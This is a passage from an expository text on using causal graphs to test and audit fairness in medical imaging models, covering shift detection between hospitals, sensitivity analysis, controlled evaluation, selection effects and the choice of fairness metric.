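Data can rule out a causal graph but can't prove it correct. A missing arrow often implies an independence that an analyst can test. The brain-scan graph, for example, implies that doctors diagnose Alzheimer's disease equally often in old and young patients who truly have it. If doctors had diagnosed 90% of the younger patients but only 70% of the older ones in a sample whose disease was confirmed by post-mortem examination, the graph would need another arrow. Equal rates would be consistent with the graph, but also with every other graph that implies the same independence.

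A graph with an arrow between every pair of measured variables implies no independence between them, so data from a single hospital cannot contradict it. Adding a second hospital gives the analyst more to test, because the analyst must then specify in the graph which mechanisms differ between the two hospitals.

### Testing for differences between two hospitals

*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris et al., 2022) uses this idea to study why a model that is equally accurate for all groups at one hospital can become unfair at another. It adds the environment E to a graph of group A, label Y and image X. An arrow from E to a variable means that the variable's distribution, given its other causes, differs between the two hospitals. E → A could represent an older population, E → X a different camera, and E → Y a different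 rate of disease or a different way of labelling it.

The missing arrows determine which fairness results carry over to the new hospital. For a model that takes only the image as input, the gap in demographic parity stays the same if X ⊥ E | A, and the gap in equalised odds stays the same if X ⊥ E | {A, Y}. Both conditions hold if the hospitals differ only in the ages of their patients, but neither holds if they also use different cameras.

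To test for an arrow from E to some variable U, the analyst goes through five steps.

1. Read U's assumed causes off the graph. If there is no arrow E → U, patients with the same causes should have the same distribution of U at both hospitals.
2. Use part of the data to train a classifier that predicts, from those causes, which hospital a patient came from.
3. Use the classifier's predictions to weight the remaining patients so that the causes have the same distribution at both hospitals. Patients whose combination of causes is rare at their own hospital count for more.
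4. Compare the weighted averages of U with a t-test, which measures whether the difference is larger than chance would explain.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on 100 random resamples of the data and combine the results.

If U has no causes in the graph, the analyst can compare the hospitals directly. In the invented example below, U is the label and its only cause is age.

| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
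| Young patients labelled ill | 40 of 800 (5%) | 25 of 500 (5%) |
| Old patients labelled ill | 40 of 200 (20%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| All patients labelled ill | 8% | 12.5% |
| Weight for each young patient | 1.25 | 2 |
| Weight for each old patient | 5 | 2 |
| Weighted share labelled ill | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Hospital 2 records more disease only because its patients are older. After weighting, the difference disappears, so the data give no reason to draw E → Y.

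Schrouff and colleagues tried the procedure on data where they knew the answer. When they compared random samples from the same dataset, between 2% and 8.5% of the tests on labels found a difference, close to the 5% expected by chance. They then removed many of the younger acne patients from one sample. The tests correctly detected a change in age and in the labels, especially acne, and no change in the images.

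In a third check, Schrouff and colleagues shuffled the labels at random. The tests detected a change in 19 of 27 labels but none in the images. They regard the image result as correct because they had not edited the images. But their graph has an arrow from label to image, so the test compares images *with a given label* before and after the shuffling, and these did differ. The test missed a real difference, so a negative result is weak evidence that an arrow is absent.

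### A skin model in Colombia and Australia

The main application was a model that uses photographs and the patient's age and sex to sort skin conditions into 26 common types and a 27th category for all others. Schrouff and colleagues trained it on 12,024 cases from a remote dermatology service in two US states. They tested it on 1,924 further US cases, 1,843 cases from Colombia, and 21,661 cases from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand. They counted an answer as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three.

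| Age | United States | Colombia | Australia and New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 88.5% | 81.9% | 87.5% |
| 30–44 | 88.4% | 80.2% | 77.6% |
| 45–64 | 88.9% | 74.7% | 68.4% |
| 65–89 | 87.8% | 69.0% | 66.2% |

The best-served and worst-served age groups were 12.86 percentage points apart in Colombia but only 1.05 points apart in the US data, so an auditor who saw only the US data could reasonably have called the model fair.

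The tests showed that the environment affected all three parts of the data. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 compared with 40, although the balance of men and women was similar. Among patients of the same age and sex, 3 of the 27 conditions differed in frequency. The images still differed after weighting for age, sex and condition. Schrouff and colleagues call this a compound shift, and it meets neither requirement for carrying over a fairness result.

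These findings explain why nobody should have relied on the US result, but they don't show how much each of the three arrows contributed to the 12.86 points. One clue is the number of photographs per case. Among women over 65 with seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, the median was three in the US and five in Colombia, though the Colombian data included only 18 such cases.

The Australian data differed from the US data in age, sex and 25 of the 27 conditions. This may be partly because the Australian dataset is almost twelve times as large as the Colombian one, which makes small differences easier to detect. Cancers were more common in the Australian data, as one would expect at a cancer clinic. However, biopsies had confirmed some of the Australian labels, while the US labels came from clinicians' opinions. Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot assess such differences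 in label quality, which only someone who knows how each dataset arose can identify.

### Later tests

The 2022 procedure needs labels from both hospitals. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) removed the need for labels at the new hospital. Its method compares the two hospitals on the disease model's scores and on image features from a general-purpose network. If either differs, the method estimates the new hospital's prevalence from the scores and resamples the old hospital's data to match it. If the image features then agree, the method reports that only prevalence has changed. If they still differ, it reports a change in image appearance, and also a change in prevalence if the scores differed before the resampling but agree after it.

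Roschewitz and colleagues created known shifts in sets of chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs by changing the mix of patients or scanners. With 1,000 new images, their method correctly identified 95% of the changes in prevalence and 85% of the cases where prevalence and appearance changed together.

Their experiments also show that a test's ability to detect differences depends heavily on how it summarises an image. No test can compare millions of pixels one by one, so the analyst first reduces each image to a few numbers, and the test can't detect any difference lost in this reduction. Tests using the disease model's scores detected fewer than 5% of the changes in the proportion of women among chest X-ray patients. Tests using features from networks trained without labels detected 85% with 250 images and all of them with 1,000. Schrouff and colleagues had summarised their photographs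 with a model trained to predict the skin condition, and found a difference between the US and Colombian images on one dimension of that summary. A richer summary might well have revealed more.

The newer method still cannot distinguish a change in patients from a change in scanner, since both alter the images. It also cannot detect a change in labelling policy, because it does not use the new labels.

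Such tests could also compare patient groups instead of hospitals. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) suggests this use for its own framework, with one group's data as the source and the other's as the target. The label-free method would be less informative for this purpose. Chest X-rays reveal a patient's sex almost perfectly, so the method would detect a difference in appearance between men and women even if diseases looked the same in both.

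*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure how much each mechanism contributes to a loss of accuracy in models that outline multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans. It estimates what would happen if only the scanning changed, or only the annotators. Because the answer depends on which one changes first, it averages each mechanism's effect over the possible orders. These averages are called Shapley values. In the heart example with interacting effects, this method would assign 5.4 of the 9 points to age and 3.6 to the scanner.

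When Gordaliza and colleagues tested a model against a different annotator's outlines, they attributed a loss of 7.4 percentage points to annotation and 1.6 to scanning. When they tested it at a different centre, they attributed 6.5 points to scanning and 2.6 to annotation. We would hope for this pattern, but the standard deviations reached 9 points and the dataset had only 53 patients. The method also takes the causal graph as given, so it cannot help researchers choose one. The study compared annotators and centres but not patient groups.

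### Different graphs, same data

Some graphs imply the same independences, so tests of independence cannot distinguish them. The graphs A → Z → Y, A ← Z ← Y and A ← Z → Y all imply that A and Y are associated but become independent given Z. Only the collider, A → Z ← Y, implies a different independence. In general, two graphs imply the same independences if they have arrows between the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes have no arrow between them.

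Data from a second hospital can sometimes provide evidence about an arrow's direction. In the two-hospital table, the risk of disease at each age is the same at both hospitals (20% for old patients), so a graph in which age affects disease only requires the hospitals to differ in their patients' ages. If disease affected age instead, the hospitals would have to differ both in how common the disease is and in how it "produces" age. Half of the ill patients are old at hospital 1 and 80% at hospital 2, while the proportions among healthy patients are 17% and 46%. These differences would also have to leave the risk at each age unchanged by coincidence. The reversed graph still fits the data, but it is much less plausible.

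The unobserved condition Z is harder to deal with. Castro and colleagues distinguish prevalence shift, a change in how common a condition is, from annotation shift, a change in how people label it. A test for E → Y can detect both but can't tell them apart, because it uses only the labels. The same is true when comparing groups, which is why the scar and missed-diagnosis histories could fit the same table. Jones and colleagues accept that independence tests may be enough when only a limited set of causal structures is possible. For instance, an analyst who already knows that every label comes from a biopsy can attribute a difference in labels to prevalence or selection.

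Selection can mislead a test because unequal scan rates can create a difference in disease rates that the population doesn't have, or hide a real one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people in group 1 and 50 of 1,000 in group 2 are ill, and doctors scan everyone who is ill. If they also scan 450 healthy people from group 1 and 225 from group 2, the prevalence in the dataset is 18.2% in both groups. A test would find no association between group and disease, although the disease is twice as common in group 1. Schrouff and colleagues leave sampling bias and missing data to future work.

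### What public datasets leave out

Facts about how the data arose can settle what these tests cannot, but public datasets often omit them.

| Part of the graph | What the analyst needs to know | Common problem |
|---|---|---|
| Selection (S) | Why doctors ordered each scan, and whom they did not refer | The dataset contains only people who had a scan |
| Image (X) | Scanner, exposure settings and image processing | Most public chest X-ray datasets do not document these |
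| Label (Y) | Who or what produced the label, and from what information | Software extracted most labels from reports, with errors |
| Sensitive attribute (A) | Who recorded race or sex, and with which categories | Entries are missing, or small groups disappear into "other" |

*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) describes the problems with images and labels in four large collections: MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and PadChest. Each comes from a single hospital or research centre. In one MIMIC-CXR example, the radiologist wrote that there was nothing "to suggest pneumonia", but the software labelled the patient as having it. MIMIC-CXR includes the radiologists' reports, so an analyst can find such errors and may also learn the reason for the scan. ChestX-ray14 provides neither its reports nor its labelling algorithm.

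The images contain traces of undocumented factors. Rafferty and Rajan trained a model that identified, with almost perfect accuracy, which of the four collections an X-ray came from.

Even the sensitive attribute may mean different things in different places. In the dermatology study, clinicians recorded the sex of most US patients, whereas patients in Colombia reported their own. A race column could contain the patient's own answer or a receptionist's guess, and an arrow from race to label means something different in each case.

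The international project STANDING Together has drawn up a standard for documenting health datasets. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) sets out its 29 recommendations, to which more than 350 people from 58 countries contributed. Eighteen of them concern documentation, according to HTN's *Research study involving 350 experts from 58 countries offers recommendations* (2025). These are for dataset compilers, who should be open about a dataset's contents and limitations. The others are for developers, who should look for biases and test how their choices affect different groups, especially those with worse health.

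Alderman and colleagues want readers to treat missing documentation as a limitation in its own right, and say the recommendations should be used to prompt inquiry rather than as a checklist. Rafferty and Rajan ask for more specific details, including the version of the labelling software and how it handled uncertain phrases such as "cannot exclude effusion".

Good documentation would help an analyst decide which arrows to draw, but it would not usually show how strong they are. For example, a note that software labelled the Spanish reports suggests an arrow from language to label, but someone has to reread a sample of reports to estimate how many labels are wrong. A dataset's documentation also cannot describe the illnesses of people who never had a scan, so selection has to be studied with other data, such as hospital surveys or disease registries.

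### Asking a language model for the graph

Language models are trained on a great deal of medical text, so an analyst might use one to draft the graph. *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* (Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that gives the model only the names and descriptions of the variables. The model generates three complete graphs, a program scores them, and the model merges the best two and edits the result. The program then removes any remaining loops.

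One test used an Alzheimer's disease graph with 11 variables and 19 arrows. Over five runs, the new method's graphs differed from the reference graph by 9.4 arrows on average. Graphs made by asking about one variable at a time differed by 13.0, and those made by asking about each pair separately differed by 17.8.

Nagesh and colleagues then asked whether the graphs would support the right conclusion about fairness. In the reference graph, sex has a negative effect on memory and thinking test scores through brain volume. The graphs led to the wrong conclusion in 12 of the 15 runs across the three methods, including all five runs of the new method. In four of those five, sex had no arrows, so an auditor would have concluded that sex made no difference. The final editing step contributed to these errors. It improved the graphs overall, but its instruction to delete weakly justified arrows led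 the model to remove every arrow from sex in three runs.

Established algorithms that learn a graph from data did no better. Nagesh and colleagues ran four of them on 100 simulated patients, and three found no path from sex to the test score. The fourth gave the right result only because errors along nine paths happened to cancel.

The study used the July 2024 version of the language model GPT-4o-mini. Models available in late 2026 are far more capable, so these error rates are weak evidence of how well they would do. The study also examined only one pathway, in simulated data. It still shows that a single missing arrow can reverse the conclusion of a fairness audit while barely changing the graph's overall score. This can happen whether a person or a model drafted the graph, so an analyst should check each arrow on the disputed pathways and ask a clinician about every arrow absent from them.

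### How many hidden cases would close a gap

An analyst who can't establish whether an arrow exists can instead work out how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. This is called sensitivity analysis.

Suppose that a model flags 80 of 100 recorded cases in one group and 90 of 900 recorded non-cases. Its recorded false positive rate is 10%, compared with 6% in the other group. Doctors may have missed some disease in the first group, so that h of the 900 recorded non-cases are really ill. If the model flags these hidden cases at the same 80% rate, then

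true false positive rate = (90 − 0.8h) / (900 − h).

The rate falls to 6% when h is about 49. Labelling errors would then explain the whole gap, and the doctors would have missed 49 of 149 cases, or a third. Clinicians can judge whether that is believable. They can also check it, because about 39 of the 90 patients counted as false alarms would have to be ill.

The 80% figure rests on the causal assumption that labelling errors don't depend on how the scan looks, as in the graph X ← Z → Y. But if radiologists labelled the scans by reading them, they probably missed the subtle cases, which the model is also likely to miss.

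| Share of hidden cases that the model flags | Hidden cases needed to close the gap | Share of all cases that doctors missed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 38 | 28% |
| 80% | 49 | 33% |
| 50% | 82 | 45% |
| 30% | 150 | 60% |
| 10% | No number is enough | – |

If the model flags only 10% of the hidden cases, the same rate as for all recorded non-cases, removing them leaves the false positive rate at 10%. If it instead flags 50% of 82 hidden cases, the false positive rates match, but the model's true sensitivity in this group drops from 80% to 66%. The calculation also assumes that the other group's labels are correct.

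An auditor can also calculate the range of possible false positive rates without guessing the flagging rate. If up to 49 recorded non-cases are ill, the actual false positive rate is between 4.8%, if the model flagged all 49, and 10.6%, if it flagged none. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) automates this kind of calculation. The auditor draws a graph of the suspected bias and sets a limit on its size, such as the share of wrong labels. A program then finds the smallest and largest values of a fairness measure compatible with the data.

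Fawkes and colleagues first reproduced bounds that Fogliato and colleagues had derived by hand for COMPAS, a US dataset on reoffending. Those bounds allow for offences that went unrecorded but not for false records of offences, the same one-sided error as in the hidden-cases example. Assuming that the errors did not depend on a person's other features made the bounds much narrower. Fawkes and colleagues warn that an unrealistic assumption of this kind can give false reassurance, and recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible.

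With few assumptions, however, the bounds can become too wide to use. Fawkes and colleagues studied a model trained to satisfy equalised odds on a dataset for predicting income, allowing for up to 5% wrong labels and 5% of the population missing from the data. In the worst case, where the errors fall on exactly the people who would change the result most, the violation of equalised odds reached its maximum possible value. Across 14 datasets from areas such as finance and criminal justice, demographic parity was the most robust measure, since it does not use the label, and equality of positive predictive value was among the most fragile.

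Similar methods exist for unmeasured common causes. In the heart example, if unrecorded severity of illness accounts for c of the 10 points that a portable scan adds, the effect of sex through the scanner is 0.3 × (10 − c). Severity would have to account for half of the 10 points to reduce this effect from 3 points to 1.5. For models with curved relationships, *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (2019) gives a procedure for calculating the largest possible difference between two counterfactually fair predictors when a hidden common cause has distorted one of them. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) develops a neural-network framework for such analyses.

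### When several disparities act together

Most of the examples so far change one thing at a time, but a real dataset may combine differences in prevalence, presentation, labelling and selection. Pfohl and colleagues include such combinations among their graphs and call them "complex shift".

Two disparities can cancel out in the recorded data. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 patients in group 1 are ill and 100 of 1,000 in group 2, but doctors miss a third of the cases in group 1 and none in group 2. The recorded prevalence is then 10% in both groups. A test finds no association between group and label, so the analyst may wrongly leave out the arrows from group to disease and from group to label. Algorithms that learn graphs from data usually assume that such cancellations do not happen, an assumption known as faithfulness. This is reasonable when the strengths of the arrows are unrelated, but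 less safe in medicine, where the group with worse access to doctors may have both more disease and more missed diagnoses.

A cause is also harder to identify when it occurs alongside others. When Roschewitz and colleagues changed both the prevalence of pneumonia and the proportion of women, their method recognised the combination in 97% of trials on one chest X-ray dataset but only 75% on another, even with 1,000 images. Jones and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no image-analysis method that could handle fair and unfair mechanisms at the same time.

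A correction designed for one difference can fail when there are several. Schrouff and colleagues trained a model on patient records from general intensive care units to predict who would stay longer than three days, then applied it to cardiac units. The patients in the two settings differed in age, sex, other illnesses and treatment, probably because they had been admitted for different reasons, which were not included in the model's inputs. In both settings, the model's accuracy varied by about 7 percentage points between age groups. Adjusting the predictions to satisfy equalised odds by age reduced this gap to 0.8 points in the general units but widened it to 11.4 points in the cardiac units.

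## Comparing error rates between groups under an assumed graph

As the ADNEX example showed, a model can have identical error rates in two groups even though the probability of illness after a positive result differs greatly between them. In an invented example, a sign appears on the scans of 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones in both groups. A model flags everyone with the sign, so its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity 90% in each group. The recorded prevalence is 20% in group 1 and 5% in group 2.

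| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged | 160 of 200 | 40 of 50 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 80 of 800 | 95 of 950 |
| Positive predictive value | 160/240 = 66.7% | 40/135 = 29.6% |

The meaning of this 37-point gap depends on the causal graph. If the disease really is rarer in group 2, the gap follows from Bayes' rule, and retraining could not close it without changing these error rates.

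Selection could also produce the table. Perhaps 5% of people in each group are ill, but in group 1 doctors scanned everyone who was ill and only about a fifth of those who were healthy. A clinic that scanned everyone would then find a positive predictive value of 29.6% in both groups.

Alternatively, doctors may have missed half of the disease cases in group 2, at random. Then another 50 patients in that group would be ill, and the model flagged 40 of them, so the actual positive predictive value would be 80/135, or 59.3%. The false positive rate in group 2 would be 55/900, or 6.1%, rather than the recorded 10%, so the two groups' error rates would differ even though they looked equal in the recorded data.

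### Six graphs of how groups differ

Pfohl and colleagues analysed six graphs, assuming in each that the labels are correct and the data represent the intended patients. The image causes the label in three of the graphs, and the label causes the image in the other three.

| Graph | Differs between groups | Same in all groups | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift (X → Y) | Mix of images, P(X) | Label given image, P(Y \| X) | One group has more scans that are hard to read |
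| Outcome shift (X → Y) | P(Y \| X) | P(X) | Radiologists apply a stricter rule to one group's scans |
| Complex causal shift (X → Y) | P(X) and P(Y \| X) | – | Both of the above |
| Label shift (Y → X) | Prevalence, P(Y) | Image given label, P(X \| Y) | The disease is rarer in one group but looks the same |
| Presentation shift (Y → X) | P(X \| Y) | P(Y) | Dense tissue hides tumours in one group |
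| Complex anticausal shift (Y → X) | P(Y) and P(X \| Y) | – | Both of the above |

In all these graphs, Pfohl and colleagues assume hidden factors whose distribution varies between groups, rather than drawing an arrow from the group to the image or label. This avoids the question of whether race or sex can be a cause. The graphs have no separate variable for the true condition, so if radiologists wrongly apply a stricter rule to one group, the analysis treats their labels as correct.

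Label shift resembles what Jones and colleagues call a prevalence disparity, but it is a stronger assumption because X here is the whole image. If a scan shows a patient's sex as well as the disease, P(X | Y) differs between men and women, and the graph represents a complex shift instead. Label shift applies to such scans only if the model uses no feature that reveals the group.

### What the best possible model achieves

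The best model that uses only the image gives each patient the score P(Y = 1 | X). The best group-aware model also uses the patient's group and gives the score P(Y = 1 | X, A). The table lists which fairness criteria each graph guarantees for these models. "No" means the criterion could hold only by coincidence or under a further assumption.

| Graph | Sufficiency, image only | Sufficiency, group-aware | Separation, image only | Separation, group-aware |
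|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Label shift | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The other four | No | Yes | No | No |

The best group-aware model always satisfies sufficiency, because its score already includes all the information that group membership gives about the label. Under label shift, ill patients' images have the same distribution in every group, and so do healthy patients' images. Any model that uses only the image therefore satisfies separation, with equal error rates across groups, even if it is badly trained.

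The opening example is a case of label shift if its labels are correct. Across both groups, 200 of the 375 patients with the sign are ill, so the best image-only model gives everyone with the sign a score of 53%. Its error rates are the same in both groups at every cut-off, but 53% is too low for group 1 and too high for group 2. The best group-aware model gives patients with the sign the correct scores, 66.7% in group 1 and 29.6% in group 2. With a shared threshold of 50%, it flags everyone with the sign in group 1 and nobody in group 2, so its sensitivity is 80% in group 1 and zero in group 2. An auditor who compared only sensitivities would reject the group-aware model, even though its scores are more accurate.

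None of the six graphs guarantees that even the best model will perform equally well in every group on every metric. Equal performance on every metric would require the score R and label Y to have the same joint distribution in each group A, which Pfohl and colleagues write as {R, Y} ⊥ A. Individual metrics can still match by chance, as in a case van Amsterdam describes where two changes in the mix of patients offset each other and leave AUROC the same.

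Covariate shift can produce a large gap in error rates between groups even when the model has no flaw. This can happen when radiologists label scans by the same rule in both groups, but group 2 has more ambiguous scans.

| Type of scan | Share labelled positive | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0% | 700 | 700 |
| Doubtful | 40% | 100 | 200 |
| Obvious | 90% | 200 | 100 |

A perfectly fitted model gives scores of 0%, 40% and 90%. At a cut-off of 50% it flags only the obvious scans, so its sensitivity is 180/220 (82%) in group 1 and 90/170 (53%) in group 2. Accuracy is 94% in group 1 and 91% in group 2, and AUROC is 0.98 and 0.96 respectively. Positive predictive value is 90% in both groups, as sufficiency would suggest. Van Amsterdam notes that discrimination improves when fewer patients have a risk close to 50%, as in group 1.

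### Comparing each group with similar patients

If a difference in patient mix explains a gap, the gap should disappear once the mix is the same. Pfohl and colleagues test this with a method they call controlled evaluation, which builds on work by Cai and colleagues. The method has four steps for a group a.

1. Choose a control variable V that might explain the gap, such as the image, the label or the model's score.
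2. Estimate, from V alone, each patient's probability of belonging to group a.
3. Weight every patient in the whole population by that probability. The weighted population then has the same distribution of V as group a.
4. Calculate T = (performance in group a) − (performance in the weighted population).

If T is zero, V explains the difference between the group and the population. In the example with doubtful scans, V is the type of scan, and accuracy is 91% in group 2 and 92.5% in the two groups combined. Each scan is weighted by the fraction of its type that comes from group 2, which is a half for clear scans, two-thirds for doubtful ones and a third for obvious ones. The weighted population then contains 700 clear, 200 doubtful and 100 obvious scans, the same as group 2. The model's accuracy on it is also 91%, so T is zero.

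The weights are probabilities, so none can exceed 1. An analyst could instead reweight group 2 to resemble the whole population, but would then have to divide by the same probabilities. If a type of patient is rare in group 2, one such patient might count as much as hundreds of others, which makes the result unstable.

Which variable to control for depends on the graph. For any image-only model, controlling for the image explains the gap under covariate shift, and controlling for the label explains it under label shift. In the opening example, accuracy is 88% in group 1 and 89.5% in group 2, and the difference vanishes once both groups have the same share of ill patients. Under the other four graphs, neither the image nor the label is enough. If the model is the best group-aware one, controlling for its score explains the gap under all six graphs. The gap then comes from a difference in how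 many patients have a risk that makes them hard to classify.

The method can also test a graph. If the model uses only the image and V is the image, a nonzero T is evidence against the covariate shift assumption, Y ⊥ A | X, because it suggests that the group adds information about the label beyond what the image provides.

### How a poor model can pass

Controlled evaluation can hide the part of an accuracy gap that comes from poor training. Suppose a model was trained on few doubtful scans and scores all of them at 60% instead of 40%. It now flags them, although most have negative labels. Accuracy falls from 94% to 92% in group 1 and from 91% to 87% in group 2, so the gap grows from 3 points to 5. Because the model makes the same mistakes on doubtful scans from either group, controlling for the type of scan still gives T = 0. Scan type therefore appears to explain all 5 points, although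 better training would remove 2 of them.

Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Their theory describes the best possible model, and they leave for future work how to separate that model's unavoidable errors from errors due to limited data. An auditor can partly separate the two by training a stronger model, or a separate one for each group, and checking whether the gap shrinks.

Controlling for the score has a similar flaw. In the opening example, a model could give every patient in group 1 a score of 20% and every patient in group 2 a score of 5%, using no information from the scans. It would still be perfectly calibrated and satisfy sufficiency.

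Medical images add another difficulty because many of them reveal the patient's group. When V is such an image, nearly all the weight goes to patients already in group a. The method then compares the group with itself, so T is close to zero whatever the cause of the gap.

### Simulated patients and census records

Pfohl and colleagues tested their predictions on simulated data. For each graph, they simulated 50,000 people for training and 20,000 for testing, each with a single numerical feature in place of an image. Some models used only this feature, some used the feature and the group, and others were trained separately for each group.

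The results generally matched the theory. Giving the model the group as an input improved its predictions under every graph except covariate shift, though not in a test where the feature already revealed the group. Predictions improved on both log loss, which penalises inaccurate probabilities, and net benefit, which weighs correct positive calls against false ones. Sensitivity and specificity often moved in opposite directions, so an auditor who checked only one could have mistaken the better model for the worse one. Controlling for the feature removed the gap between groups only under covariate shift or when the feature revealed the group. Controlling for the label removed it only under label shift, and only when the model did not receive the group.

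They then used US census survey records from California, for which nobody knows the true graph. One task was to predict whether a working adult earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other was to predict whether a person on a low income had public health insurance. They grouped people by race and ethnicity. The share of high earners ranged from 20% among Hispanic people to 50% among White people.

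For insurance, knowing a person's group improved predictions for nearly every group, and the other features did not generally explain the gaps in performance. For income, the improvement was smaller and the other features explained more of the gaps. The income data therefore look closer to covariate shift, though the tests do not prove that the covariate shift graph is correct.

In the income task, the shared model also probably fitted the smallest group badly because the group had so few members. This group combined American Indian, Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander people, and made up 8,910 of about 950,000 people. A given score from the model without group membership meant something different for this group than for others. Adding group membership as an input did not correct the problem, but training a separate model for the group did.

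These experiments are good evidence that the mathematics works on tables of data, but much weaker evidence that it works on scans, where group membership is harder to estimate from the image and labels are often less reliable than survey answers.

### Rebalanced test sets

In imaging, some researchers control for differences between groups by resampling the test set instead of weighting it. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) explored this on two public X-ray collections in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. An earlier version of the paper, *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021), justifies resampling on the grounds that previous studies had split their datasets at random, so their test data had the same biases as their training data. Drawing patients with replacement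 can produce a test set in which racial groups have equal numbers, similar ages and the same disease prevalence.

In the opening example, resampling group 2 until 20% of its patients are ill would raise its positive predictive value to 66.7%, the same as in group 1. This would show that the difference in recorded prevalence accounts for the gap, but not whether biology, selection or missed diagnoses caused that difference.

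Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, used a rebalanced test set to compare ways of adapting a large pretrained X-ray model. They write that rebalancing ensures that differences in AUROC between groups can be attributed to the model's behaviour and not to prevalence. Matching prevalence does not justify this conclusion, because drawing more ill patients at random from a group does not change its expected AUROC. A gap could still come from differences in anatomy, stage of disease or labels. Software extracted the labels from radiology reports, and the researchers counted uncertain cases as negative.

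### When selection shaped the data

So far we have assumed that the dataset represents the patients the model will serve. If it does not, a model can pass every test on the dataset and still be unfair in the clinic. Pfohl and colleagues ask which properties of the best model carry over from the selected patients to the full population. The scores carry over if selection (S) gives no further information about the label (Y) once the model's inputs are known (S ⊥ Y | inputs). Whether the scores of the best group-aware model carry over therefore depends on what influenced selection.

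| Selection depends on | Calibration in the full population | Sufficiency in the full population |
|---|---|---|
| Image, group or both | Yes | Yes |
| Label only | No | Yes |
| Label together with image or group | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

If selection depends only on the label, it multiplies the odds of disease by the same factor in every group. The scores are wrong, but a given score still corresponds to the same true risk in every group. If selection also depends on the group, the factors differ, as in the earlier example of unequal scan rates, where they were 2 and 5. There, a score of 64% would correspond to a true risk of 47% in group 1 and 26% in group 2. An auditor with only the dataset would find perfect calibration in both groups. Controlled evaluation would not reveal the problem either, because it reweights only the patients who were scanned.

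Separation, meaning equal error rates across groups, is less fragile. Pfohl and colleagues list it as guaranteed in the full population only when there is label shift, the model uses only the image, and selection does not depend on the group. The condition on selection seems unnecessary. Under label shift, ill patients' images have the same distribution in every group of the full population, so any function of the image has equal error rates there, however developers selected the training patients. Selection can still mislead the auditor. If a hospital discards blurred scans from one group but keeps them from another, the dataset may show a gap in sensitivity that the full population does not have.

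### Metrics that preserve or change the pattern in the data

All the comparisons above treat the recorded labels as the standard. In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell call a fairness metric bias-preserving if a classifier that reproduces every label exactly would always satisfy it, and bias-transforming otherwise. Equal opportunity, equalised odds and calibration are bias-preserving, while demographic parity, counterfactual fairness and path-specific criteria are bias-transforming. Of the 20 metrics in a 2018 review, 13 are bias-preserving, though two of these qualify only if perfect prediction is possible without the sensitive attribute.

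The conflict between equalised odds and sufficiency is about how to distribute a model's mistakes, because a perfect classifier satisfies both. Choosing between equalised odds and demographic parity also involves a judgement about the labels, because even a perfect classifier violates demographic parity when recorded prevalence differs between groups.

Conditional demographic parity, which lies between these two, requires equal rates of positive predictions among people who share a chosen characteristic, such as the same stage of disease. Equalised odds is the special case where that characteristic is the recorded label. Anyone who uses equalised odds therefore accepts that a difference in labels justifies a difference in predictions.

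Wachter and colleagues consider both kinds of metric suitable for auditing a system. For decisions about people, they recommend bias-transforming metrics where the field has a history of unacceptable inequality and the law aims to reduce inequality, not merely to treat like cases alike. They argue that EU non-discrimination law has this aim. Under that law, a neutral-looking practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage must have a legitimate purpose and use proportionate means. A developer who relies on a bias-preserving metric may have to justify the inequality the system inherits from its data.

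Most of Wachter and colleagues' examples come from hiring, lending and education, and their recommendation does not apply directly to diagnosis. A job offer benefits almost anyone who receives it, but a positive diagnosis harms someone without the disease. They see a similar danger in lending, where blindly enforcing demographic parity could give loans to people who cannot repay them and leave disadvantaged groups worse off.

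For medical imaging, Jones and colleagues apply this division to the causal pathways. They recommend bias-preserving metrics if every pathway is fair. If some are unfair, they recommend using bias-transforming metrics and making the model as accurate as possible within each group. They warn that gaps in performance mean little on their own when a disease looks different in different groups.

Many datasets will contain both fair and unfair pathways. Suppose that the disease in the opening example truly affects 20% of group 1 and 10% of group 2 for biological reasons, and that doctors missed half of the cases in group 2. The recorded gap in prevalence is then 15 points, of which 10 are legitimate. Equalised odds allows the full 15-point gap, while demographic parity allows no gap. A path-specific criterion could allow just the 10 legitimate points, but the analyst would need to know the graph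 and the share of missed cases.

Once the model is in use, an auditor can check demographic parity from the predictions alone. Checking equalised odds also requires correct diagnoses, including for patients with negative predictions, and hospitals rarely biopsy those patients.

Accuracy within each group serves fairness only under some conditions. Pfohl and colleagues mention two: patients at higher risk benefit more from the intervention, and there is enough of it for everyone. When surgery is rationed, the second condition fails and the first may fail too.

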